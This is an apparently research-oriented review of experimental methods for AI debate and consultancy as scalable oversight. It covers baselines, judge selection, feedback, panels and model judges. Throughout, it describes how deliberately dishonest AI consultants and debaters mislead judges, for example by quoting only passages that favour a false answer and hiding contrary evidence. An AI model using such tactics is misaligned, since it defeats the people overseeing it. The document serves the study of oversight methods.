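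| Judges with full access to the evidence | Debate beat reading the evidence directly, which is unlikely, so this comparison mainly shows how far short debate falls |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges who saw a debate scored 28 points higher than judges with no help and 10 points higher than those with a single adviser, but probably slightly lower than those who read the whole story. Parrish and colleagues, who compared arguments with quoted snippets, found no clear benefit from the arguments. Some studies use each judge's own earlier answer as the baseline, and that baseline depends heavily on who the judges are.

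### One adviser who may be lying

Consultancy, the usual comparison, replaces the two debaters with one consultant. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, a coin flip assigns the consultant one of the two answers. The judge sees both answers, questions the consultant for as many rounds as seem worthwhile, and then decides.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. A model trained this way might mislead people on only some questions. In consultancy, the adviser has to argue for a false answer half the time, so experimenters can measure how well judges cope with misleading advice.

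The table gives judge accuracy in the two studies that established these comparisons. The first two rows come from Michael and colleagues, and the others come from Khan and colleagues.

| Judges and debaters | Debate | Consultancy | No help | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people | 84% | 74% | Not tested | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested | About 92.5% (estimate) |
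| People judging GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| A model judging GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

An overall accuracy figure for consultancy can make it hard to tell how the judges decided. If consultants argue for the right answer half the time, a judge who believes every consultant and a judge who believes none both average 50 per cent. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the consultant argued for the right answer and cases where the consultant argued for the wrong one.

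Judges were right 60 per cent of the time with dishonest human consultants and 74 per cent of the time overall. If there were equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, judges must have been right about 88 per cent of the time with the honest ones. When the consultant was GPT-4, which lied badly, judges were right more often with dishonest consultants than with honest ones.

The human results of Khan and colleagues seem to follow the first pattern. Judges were wrong in 22 per cent of consultancies. In 74 per cent of those errors, or about 16 of the 22 percentage points, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If half the consultants were dishonest, judges were right at most 67 per cent of the time with dishonest consultants and at least 88 per cent of the time with honest ones.

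A dishonest consultant can quote only the passages that fit the false answer. If the judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or there is none to give. Michael and colleagues found this failure in 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies. In a debate, an opponent could quote the missing passage.

### If advisers are usually right

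A consultant who argues for the right answer only half the time may be too easy to beat, because people consult AI systems that are right much more often than that. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* calls consultancy a weak baseline for this reason, even though debate beat it on every type of task in that study. The evidence for debate would be stronger if judges who saw a debate did clearly better than judges with no help, or as well as judges who could read the source text.

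The two halves of the consultancy results show how much the coin flip matters. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the adviser is right, *h* the judge's accuracy with an adviser who is right, and *w* the judge's accuracy with one who is wrong. Overall accuracy is

*rh* + (1 − *r*)*w*.

The next table uses the figures from Michael and colleagues, with *h* = 88 and *w* = 60 for human consultants and *h* = 74 and *w* = 87 for GPT-4. The last column is for a judge who accepts everything the adviser says.

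| Adviser is right | Judge with a human consultant | Judge with GPT-4 as consultant | Always agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 74.0% | 80.5% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 79.6% | 77.9% | 70% |
| 90% of the time | 85.2% | 75.3% | 90% |

With human consultants, debate's 10-point lead shrinks to about 4 points when the consultant is right 70 per cent of the time, and disappears at about 86 per cent. At that point, the judge would score higher by always agreeing with the consultant. When GPT-4 is the consultant, the judge's score falls as the consultant becomes more honest, because there are fewer clumsy lies to catch.

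These projections assume that judges behave the same way whatever the adviser's record, but people will trust an adviser more if they know it is usually right. An adviser's natural mistakes may also be harder to catch than assigned ones, because they tend to occur on difficult questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why their model judges did worse with consultants who had chosen a wrong answer than with those who had been assigned one.

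A researcher who had used the coin flip in debate experiments defended it in the comments on *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), a post that proposes a replacement. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge can score 90 per cent by always agreeing with it, without supervising anything. Starting both conditions at 50 per cent makes it easier to see how much information each procedure adds.

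For example, suppose that debate verdicts are right 84 per cent of the time, whichever answer the model prefers. If the model is right on 90 per cent of questions and a verdict goes against it, the chance that the model is right after all is

(0.9 × 0.16) / (0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.84) ≈ 63 per cent.

Judges do best to side with the model every time, so the debates appear worthless. If the model is right on only 70 per cent of questions, the same calculation gives 31 per cent, and judges should follow the verdict. The debates are equally informative in both cases. Comparing debate with a coin flip is therefore suitable for measuring what an opponent adds, but it does not show whether debate would improve on a model that developers already have good reason to trust.

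In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people with a more realistic adviser. They chose questions that were hard for non-specialists and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. They told 192 online participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the others went straight to the chat.

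Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, although it did help on questions the model had got wrong. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a small loss on the rest could have cancelled the benefit. For example, a 12-point gain when the model was wrong and a 4-point loss when it was right would average to zero (0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 4 = 0). One model wrote both arguments, with no rebuttals, so this was a weaker treatment than a debate.

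In another experiment, participants could check GPT-4's answers online, and some also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had scored higher than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy can score higher than either alone even if nobody spots a bad argument, so experimenters need to compare debate with it too. They can estimate its score from participants' unaided answers, their confidence in those answers, and the model's own answers.

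### Letting the adviser choose its side

In open consultancy, Roger's alternative to the coin flip, the expert picks an answer and then justifies it. During training, the expert's reward is the probability that the judge gives to that answer. After training, the expert's choice on each new question is final, so no judge has to evaluate it.

If the true answer is easier to defend, a model rewarded only for being convincing will choose to argue for it, even if the model might otherwise be deceptive. Suppose a judge accepts the best case for the true answer 60 per cent of the time and the best case for the false one 50 per cent of the time. In ordinary consultancy, where the model is assigned each answer half the time, the judge would be right (60 + 50)/2 = 55 per cent of the time. In open consultancy, a model that knew these figures would always choose the true answer, and the judge would be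 right 60 per cent of the time. If the figures were reversed, the judge would be right 45 per cent of the time in ordinary consultancy and 40 per cent in open consultancy.

According to *Open consultancy*, this method can even beat debate. If judges are erratic, a debate verdict may depend on how the judge happens to react to the two arguments. The open consultant chooses the side that is more convincing on average, so the erratic reactions cancel out. The consultant can also work through a long calculation before choosing a side, whereas a debater assigned the wrong answer can't support its case with a calculation that leads to the right one.

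Akbir Khan, who co-wrote the debate study discussed above, objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on whether anyone answers it. A consultant could give a non-expert a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational. The two proofs might be equally convincing alone, but the false one may stop being convincing when an opponent attacks it. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, but thought only experiments could show when the difference begins to matter.

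Researchers have so far mostly tested a simpler version, in which the model chooses the answer it believes and nobody trains it to be convincing. Elasky and colleagues used this version in their one-sided condition, where the proposer defended its own solution. Kenton and colleagues simulated it by reusing the transcripts in which a consultant's assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They applied the same method to debate, treating the debater assigned the model's own answer as the model's advocate, and called this open debate.

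The models' own answers were right 88 per cent of the time on tasks where only they could read a source text, 84 per cent on the other text-only tasks and 71 per cent on questions with images. Model judges did slightly better without an opponent when the model had chosen correctly, but much better with one when it had chosen wrongly. On the source-text tasks, the first effect outweighed the second, so overall accuracy was higher in open consultancy.

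This overall score gives little weight to the cases that matter most for supervision, those where the model is wrong. When a model is right 88 per cent of the time, losing one point of accuracy on the cases it gets right cancels a gain of about 7 points on the cases it gets wrong (88/12 ≈ 7.3). Reporting the two kinds of case separately lets readers decide how much weight to give to catching errors. It also makes sense to compare open consultancy with open debate, because comparing it with ordinary debate would change both who picks the answer and whether there is an opponent.

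### Hearing both sides without a debate

If debate beats a single consultant, the judge may have benefited from hearing a case for each answer rather than from the exchange between the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates these possibilities with three kinds of consultancy. The results below all come from a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge.

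| Condition | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | The same speeches for both answers in one transcript | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers by debaters who can respond to each other | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy corrects for a judge who trusts every adviser too much. Let *p* be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing a consultant defend it, and *f* the probability given to the false answer after hearing a different consultant defend that one. The combined probability of the true answer is

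(*p* + 1 − *f*)/2.

If *p* is 80 per cent and *f* is 70 per cent, the judge believes both consultants and so gets one of the two single consultancies wrong. The combined probability of the true answer is (80 + 30)/2 = 55 per cent, so the combined judgement is correct. Combining the two gives the true answer whenever *p* is greater than *f*, even if both are far too high.

Unlike separate judgements, a double consultancy lets judges compare the two cases directly and notice, for example, that only one has evidence for its main claim. Debate also lets the two sides reply to each other. Adding replies gained only 2 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage did not require them.

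Even those 2 points may not come from replies. Arnesen and colleagues used consultants trained to persuade a judge without opposition and debaters trained to win against an opponent, and they think this difference in training may explain the gap. An experimenter could isolate the effect of replies by using the same debaters in two conditions and, in one, hiding each side's speeches from the other. Single consultancy also had half as many speeches as debate, so it may have done worse partly because the judge had less to read.

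Double consultancy is easy to run with people, since each judge reads two independent cases. In an ensembled version, two judges could each hear one side, and the experimenter would average their probabilities. Nobody has run the whole sequence with human judges. The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues comes closest to testing replies with people. It found no significant benefit from adding counter-arguments, though its judges could also search the story.

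### Preparing judges for each condition

A comparison is unfair if judges are better prepared for one condition than for the other. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and they added GPT-4 in July. The mix of participants changed over those months. By the first consultancy, both the judges and the people who would be lying to them had had time to practise. The researchers checked their results with partial controls. Running all the conditions in the same weeks, in random order, avoids the problem.

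A 2026 experiment, a new version of an image test from the original debate proposal, shows how much preparation can matter, at least for very simple judges. The judge, a small neural network, has to identify a picture from 4 of its 36 squares. In consultancy, one agent names what the picture shows and chooses all four squares, while in debate an opponent chooses two of them. The agents play almost perfectly, so the result isn't due to weak debaters.

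The researchers first used a judge trained on randomly chosen squares rather than strategically selected ones. The agent's answer was right more often with debate than with consultancy on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. They then trained a separate judge for each procedure and gave it the agent's answer. On handwritten digits, consultancy now reached 94.4 per cent, and debates in which each side chose two squares at once reached 93.3 to 94.1 per cent.

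The researchers also averaged the untrained judge's guesses over every possible choice of four squares, with no agent selecting evidence. At its best, debate beat this average by only 2.9 points, which suggests that the opponent helped mainly by stopping the agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

A network that looks at four squares is a poor model of a person reading arguments, and these agents gave no arguments. Still, human judges who know how debates work but have never questioned a dishonest consultant could produce a similar false advantage for debate. Experimenters can reduce this risk by explaining how each condition assigns answers and giving judges equal practice and feedback in each.

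### How much of the gap debate closes

A 10-point gain is more impressive when judges could have gained at most 12 points than when they could have gained 40. Khan and colleagues account for this with a measure called performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the procedure − unaided accuracy) / (ceiling − unaided accuracy).

A procedure scores zero if judges do just as well as they would alone, and 100 per cent if they do as well as someone with the full evidence. The score is negative if judges do worse than they would alone.

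Khan and colleagues calculated this for their model judges, whose ceiling they had measured by giving them the whole story, but they had no such measurement for people. They cite the 89 per cent accuracy of QuALITY's untimed readers but expect the human ceiling to be higher, because they kept only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5 per cent for a similar set of questions. Someone who assumed the answer key was perfect might use 100 per cent. The table applies each ceiling to the human accuracies of 88 per cent with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent unaided.

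| Assumed ceiling | Gap recovered by debate | Gap recovered by consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 28/29 = 97% | 18/29 = 62% |
| 92.5% | 28/32.5 = 86% | 18/32.5 = 55% |
| 100% | 28/40 = 70% | 18/40 = 45% |

Debate closed either almost all of the gap or just over two-thirds of it, depending on the ceiling. The ratio between debate's share and consultancy's stays the same because both are divided by the same gap, so a doubtful ceiling matters less when the aim is only to compare procedures. Comparing judges is riskier because their gaps can differ. The model judges also gained 28 points from debate, rising from 48 to 76 per cent, but with a ceiling of 92.5 per cent they recovered only 63 per cent of their gap.

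The share of the gap recovered also depends on the unaided score. Michael and colleagues had no unaided condition, and their judges usually started close to even odds. With a ceiling of 92.5 per cent, their human debates recovered 80 per cent of the gap if unaided judges would have scored 50 per cent, but 74 per cent if they would have scored 60, as unaided judges did in Khan and colleagues' study. The measure is least reliable when the gap is small. If unaided judges score 80 per cent and the ceiling is 85, a one-point change in debate accuracy changes the result by 20 points. Reports should therefore give the unaided, debate and ceiling accuracies.

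### Procedures without opponents

Debate can also be compared with non-adversarial methods. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two models that disagree try to settle the question together. In each round, both models look for the crux, the specific claim or step of reasoning that their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

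On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with debate. These questions had no text hidden from the judge, and debate has often done poorly in that setting. Jiang and colleagues analysed cases where the models began with different answers and at least one was correct, so a judge who chose between them at random would be right about half the time.

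If judges nearly always accept an answer that both models agree on, accuracy is roughly *t* + *uq*, where *t* is the share of cases in which both models agree on the truth, *u* is the share in which they still disagree, and *q* is the judge's accuracy when they disagree. Suppose the models agree on the truth in 40 per cent of cases, agree on a falsehood in 20 per cent and still disagree in 40 per cent. A judge who can only guess between two answers would score 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 60 per cent. In a debate neither side may switch answers, so the same judge would score 50 per cent.

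The improvement can therefore come entirely from the models correcting each other, without the judge becoming any better at telling truth from falsehood. That is useful when both models are trying to be right. Jiang and colleagues assume that they generally are, and say that a dishonest model would undermine both debate and their own method. But a study that assigns one debater to lie is testing for this danger, so results from cooperating models cannot take its place. A fair test would include some pairs in which one model secretly tries to make the other accept a false answer.

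Courts offer an older version of the same choice. In an adversarial system, such as that of the United States, each party has a lawyer who presents its case. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral official leads the investigation. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI system could fill the neutral role only if developers could train it to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve. But people can play a neutral investigator in an experiment, and psychologists and economists have compared the two systems in the laboratory.

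John Thibaut and Laurens Walker described several such experiments in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, the experimenters led some participants to expect guilt before they heard the evidence in an assault case. That expectation had less influence on the verdict when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. This supports the hope that debate can counter a judge's prior beliefs.

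In another experiment, law students playing lawyers could pay to uncover facts about a case. Partisan lawyers whose client had the weaker case searched harder than neutral investigators. As a result, the evidence they presented made the dispute look more even than it was. The same could happen in a debate if the side with the false answer searches harder for passages that seem to support it, and the judge relies on the amount of evidence on each side to decide which answer is true.

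Michael Block and colleagues (2000) compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures revealed a fact that one party wanted to hide. The inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often when the other party didn't know the fact existed, while the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some hint of it. Most debate experiments resemble the second situation, because both debaters have read the same story or are copies of the same model. An experimenter could test whether debate still works when only the dishonest debater knows about the decisive evidence by removing that evidence from the honest debater's copy of the story, then comparing debate with questioning by a neutral investigator.

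## Choosing and preparing the judges

The result of a debate experiment depends on who the judges are. Trusting judges do badly when a consultant lies to them, which makes debate look more useful by comparison than it would with suspicious judges. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, judges' accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy, where the variation came mostly from how well they handled dishonest consultants.

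### A few practised judges or many strangers

| Study | Judges | Sessions per judge | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people at New York University, who also debated | About 22 | Months of practice, with the answer revealed after every session |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 paid annotators, kept from 30 | About 45 in the main test | Two weeks of training and screening, then trial rounds |
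| Rahman and colleagues | 68 online participants, chosen from 650 by their beliefs | About 15 | Surveys of their beliefs |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 online participants | 1 | A practice round with feedback |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 online participants | 1 | Written instructions |

An experiment with novice judges could underestimate how well debate would work for developers who use it to produce training data, because they would probably hire and train their judges. Michael and colleagues' participants were unusually well prepared. They included the 12 student debaters, six members of the research team, and a Master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. All of them could learn from their own debates how a dishonest debater selects quotations.

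With so few people, however, the result depends heavily on individuals. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, almost a quarter of the total. Without those debates, accuracy would fall from 84 to about 80 per cent. The six researchers also knew what the team hoped to find, and judges can inevitably tell whether they have one adviser or two.

A small group of judges may also develop its own conventions. Michael and colleagues never told judges to punish lies severely, but judges usually voted against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. Debaters who expect this have a reason to avoid lying. Strangers judging their first debate may be more forgiving, so debaters may be more willing to risk a lie.

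Having several hundred people judge one debate each covers a wider range of people and limits any single judge's influence. But every verdict comes from a beginner, so a poor result may only mean that judging takes practice. An experimenter could measure the effect of inexperience by training a random half of a large online sample and comparing the two halves. None of the seven studies with human judges did this.

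### Selecting judges without the answer key

Khan and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers whom an annotation company had vetted for general reasoning. In the first week, the recruits judged 24 easy practice questions about articles from the online magazine *Slate* and saw the correct answer after each one. The questions were divided equally between static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. In the second week, the recruits judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the answers.

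The researchers then removed the quarter of recruits who agreed least with the other judges, and anyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality. They deliberately ignored whether the recruits had been right. If they had needed an answer key to find good judges, they would not have shown that the whole procedure works without one. They could still use easy questions for training, because developers will always have some questions whose answers they can check.

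Agreement can replace accuracy only if most judges are usually right. Let *a* be one judge's accuracy and *M* the probability that the majority of the other judges is right. If their errors are unrelated, the judge agrees with the majority with probability

*aM* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *M*).

When *M*, the share of questions the majority gets right, is 90 per cent, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with the majority on 82 per cent of questions, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time agrees on 66 per cent. Screening by agreement then removes the weaker judge. When *M* is 40 per cent, the better judge agrees on only 42 per cent of questions and the weaker one on 46 per cent, so screening removes the better judge. The method would therefore fail on questions where skilled liars fool most people, which are the questions where good judges matter most.

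When Khan and colleagues later checked the answer key, they found that agreement with the majority and accuracy ranked the judges very similarly. That is reassuring for their questions, on which the majority was usually right. They also scored the judges' explanations, a criterion that does not depend on the majority, but they based the scores on the quality of the writing, which may favour good writers over good judges.

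### Feedback between trials

Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every session. They wanted to study debate after both sides had adapted to each other, and with only a few hundred sessions, immediate feedback was the quickest way to help judges adapt. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after the training week so that judges would not keep learning during the test.

Feedback can teach judges to weigh evidence better, but it can also teach them things that would not help elsewhere, such as how one model writes when it is lying or what the writers of QuALITY questions tend to mean. Judges supervising an AI system on questions nobody can check would not receive such feedback. For most comparisons, it is therefore better to give feedback on separate practice questions until accuracy stops rising, and none during the test. Experimenters studying how judges and debaters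 adapt can keep the feedback but should report accuracy by session number.

Even without feedback, judges may find clues in the experiment's design. A judge who knows that exactly half of their consultants will lie has reason to doubt the next one after believing several in a row. Khan and colleagues avoided this by choosing the consultant's side at random each time. Some judges therefore met more liars than others, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

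### Checking that judges read the debate

Liu and colleagues tested participants' understanding of the task before it began and their understanding of the story after they gave a verdict. Asking about the story afterwards kept the questions from drawing attention to particular clues. The researchers excluded 31 of the 400 participants for failing the story check or exceeding the limit on reading speed.

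Carro and colleagues asked about a detail that neither side disputed, so that the question would not hint at the answer. They excluded people who answered incorrectly or finished too quickly. They also dropped some participants at random to balance the numbers who started with true and false beliefs. They kept 507 of about 690 people.

Exclusions can distort a comparison if one condition is harder to follow. If more people fail the check after a debate than after a consultancy, the remaining debate judges will be more attentive as a group, and debate will seem more effective than it is. Experimenters can set the exclusion rules in advance, report how many people they excluded from each condition, and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

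It is less clear what judges should be told to look for. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 88 people who correctly identified the side with the added rhetoric chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent among everyone else. Recognising the rhetoric may have made them less swayed by it. But they identified the side only after giving their verdicts, so some may have rejected a side first and then found fault with its style.

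Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Some of this difference may come from the stories, because physical evidence identifies the culprit more clearly in some than in others. To find out whether a habit like this helps, researchers would have to give a random half of the judges a warning or a checklist before the debate. Liu and colleagues suggested checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges but did not test them.

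### Judges who ask a chatbot

Attention checks do little to stop online participants from using chatbots to answer. A chatbot can answer a comprehension question and write a good explanation, and a participant can wait for a reading timer to run out. Strict checks may even increase the proportion of chatbot users in the final sample, because they remove careless people who did their own work. Carro and colleagues told participants not to use chatbots, the internet or books, but that rule depends on participants' honesty.

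Their results suggest that few participants broke it. Participants were right only 49 per cent of the time after a consultancy, whereas chatbots would have answered most of the questions correctly.

Any experimenter can run a similar check by giving the questions to an unaided group from the same website. Suppose each question has two possible answers, chatbots are right 90 per cent of the time, and people who don't use one guess. If a share *u* of the group uses a chatbot, the group's accuracy will be 50 + 40*u* per cent. It would rise noticeably, to 70 per cent, if half the group cheated, but only to 54 per cent if one person in ten did, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Supervising part of the sample, in person or by video, would provide a stricter comparison.

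### Judges who already have an opinion

Most judges of debates about stories they haven't read start with no opinion about the answer, which Michael and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. People who supervise AI systems will often have prior opinions, and Irving and Askell worried that debaters would learn to tell such judges what they already believed.

Rahman and colleagues tested this with claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, 34 whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each judge gave an answer, questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

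| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. It finished 15 points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but less than 5 points ahead among sceptical ones (p = 0.2), because consultancy affected the two groups differently.

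Going by the reported figures, mainstream judges accepted the false answer 71 per cent of the time when the consultant was dishonest, while sceptical judges accepted it 53 per cent of the time. When the consultant was honest, mainstream judges were right 86 per cent of the time and sceptical judges 82 per cent. People who distrusted the official account of COVID-19 may also have been more suspicious of an AI adviser. But the evidence that the groups really differed is weak, because a test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judges' views was not significant (p = 0.13).

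In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges switched about 60 per cent of the time when the consultant argued against their first answer, including in half of the cases where that answer had been right. This is evidence against their suggestion that consultancy did badly partly because judges resist an adviser who disagrees with them.

Both groups started at similar levels of accuracy, so people's general views about COVID-19 did little to predict whether they would be right about a particular claim. Someone who believes that masks work may still reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. An experimenter who wants to study how debate affects mistaken people has to ask judges about the claim itself. The study cannot show how people with strong views on climate change respond to debate, because only language models judged those claims.

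### Counting changes in both directions

About half of the participants in Carro and colleagues' study began with a false general belief. Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who dealt with a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The p-value is for the change in the debate judges' answers, not for the difference between debate and consultancy.

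After consultancy, 34 of the 80 people changed their answer, but the number of right answers fell by only two, because 18 people moved from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. After debates, 19 people moved from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong.

The next table shows the percentage of initially wrong answers that judges corrected and the percentage of initially right answers that they abandoned, both derived from the two studies' reported results.

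| Study and condition | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both studies, debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did, but it led fewer judges to give up right answers, probably because somebody in a debate always defends the right answer. An experiment that recruited only judges who started with the wrong answer would miss this benefit and could make debate look no better than consultancy.

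Counting both kinds of change also shows how much a gain depends on where the judges start. Let *a* be their accuracy beforehand, *c* the share of wrong answers they correct and *l* the share of right answers they abandon. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *al*.

At Carro and colleagues' rates for debate, judges who start at 41 per cent accuracy gain 16 points, those who start at 60 per cent gain about 8, and those who start at 80 per cent lose about 1. The break-even point is *c*/(*c* + *l*), which is about 77 per cent with these rates and about 75 per cent with Rahman and colleagues' rates. People who know more would probably be harder to mislead, so the true break-even point may be higher. Even so, gains from groups with different starting accuracy are not directly comparable.

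The same reasoning applies to the people who began with a false general belief. Their accuracy rose more after a debate (from 20 to 44 per cent) than that of people who began with a true one (from 62 to 70 per cent), because more of them were wrong to begin with. The two groups corrected similar shares of their wrong answers, 13 of 36 and 6 of 18.

It is also unlikely that these judges changed their answers only because they lost confidence and guessed again. Of the 23 people who switched after a debate, 19 moved from wrong to right. If those 23 had been a random selection from the group, the number would have been 13 or 14, because 59 per cent of the group was wrong at first.

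### What the first answer does to the second

Asking judges for an answer beforehand lets researchers count these changes, but it may also affect the final answer. Judges who have committed to an answer may defend it, which would make debate look less effective. They may also learn from the question what to look for as they read, or infer that the researchers expect them to change their minds.

One of Carro and colleagues' conditions gives a hint about how much giving a first answer holds people back. In it, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a new question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as people who answered the same question twice. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. It might also mean that a first answer has little effect. But the debate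 had not directly addressed the new question, which probably made that question harder, and this could have hidden a benefit of not having committed to an answer.

A cleaner test would ask a random half of the judges for an answer both before and after the debate, and the other half only after it. Any difference in final accuracy between the halves would then come from the early question. A third group could answer twice with an unrelated text in between, to show how often people change their answers without seeing a debate. Alternatively, separate judges can answer the questions unaided, as Khan and colleagues had them do. This keeps an early answer from influencing the debate judges, but it takes more people and cannot show who changed their mind.

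### Panels of judges

Several judges may do better than one if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counting their votes. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These gains of about 19 points were the largest in the study.

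Some of this comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

When independent judges are each correct with probability *p*, the accuracy of their majority vote is further from 50 per cent than *p* is, in the same direction. The members of these panels improved by 13 points on average. If they went from 45 to 58 per cent, independent panels of three would go from about 43 to 62 per cent, a gain of 19 points, which is very close to the reported gain. But after the debate, such a panel is only 4 points more accurate than a single judge, and it takes three times as many people. Experimenters should therefore compare panels with single judges on final accuracy as well as improvement.

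Voting cannot correct an error that most of the panel shares. In panels where most members started with a false general belief, the majority's accuracy rose from 19 to 42 per cent, but it was still wrong more often than right.

Khan and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of up to six judges per question, giving more weight to confident ones. This raised accuracy in debate from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98. Each judge had read a separately generated debate on the question, so pooling could cancel out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. For example, an honest debater who missed the best quotation in one transcript might have found it in another. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs several judges for each transcript and several transcripts for each question.

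Letting judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. After reading the debate, some participants discussed the question in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes, in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, but their average confidence rose from 56 out of 100 before the debate to 71 after the discussion. Other participants chatted with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Experimenters who use panels should collect independent votes first and treat any discussion as a separate condition.

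### When a model can stand in for a person

Model judges cost little and can judge thousands of debates overnight. They would be ideal for testing designs if they responded to debates as people do. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to both human and model judges, and the table compares the percentage of correct answers from each group before and after the debates.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
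|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct few of their answers but could turn many right ones wrong. A team that piloted this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned it before finding that debate helped people.

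Carro and colleagues also tried to make the models start out mistaken by instructing them to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13 per cent of the time before a debate and 8 per cent after it, whereas people who actually held a false belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent. The prompt told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its view if the debate gave it good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have treated these as conflicting instructions. Its answers may therefore reflect how well it played a role rather than how a mistaken person responds to evidence.

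Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of their human judges by giving it that person's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs. The imitations were right in up to 78.5 per cent of debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges and 69.8 per cent for GPT-4o without a persona. They may be useful supervisors, but they are not good copies of the human judges because they are much more accurate.

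The individual verdicts did not match closely either. Without a persona, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 68 per cent of debates, which Rahman and colleagues report as significantly above 50 per cent. But two judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree on 58 per cent of debates even if their errors were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With personas, agreement was 66 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent expected from accuracy alone. In debates, the personas made the model more accurate but no better at predicting what a particular person would decide.

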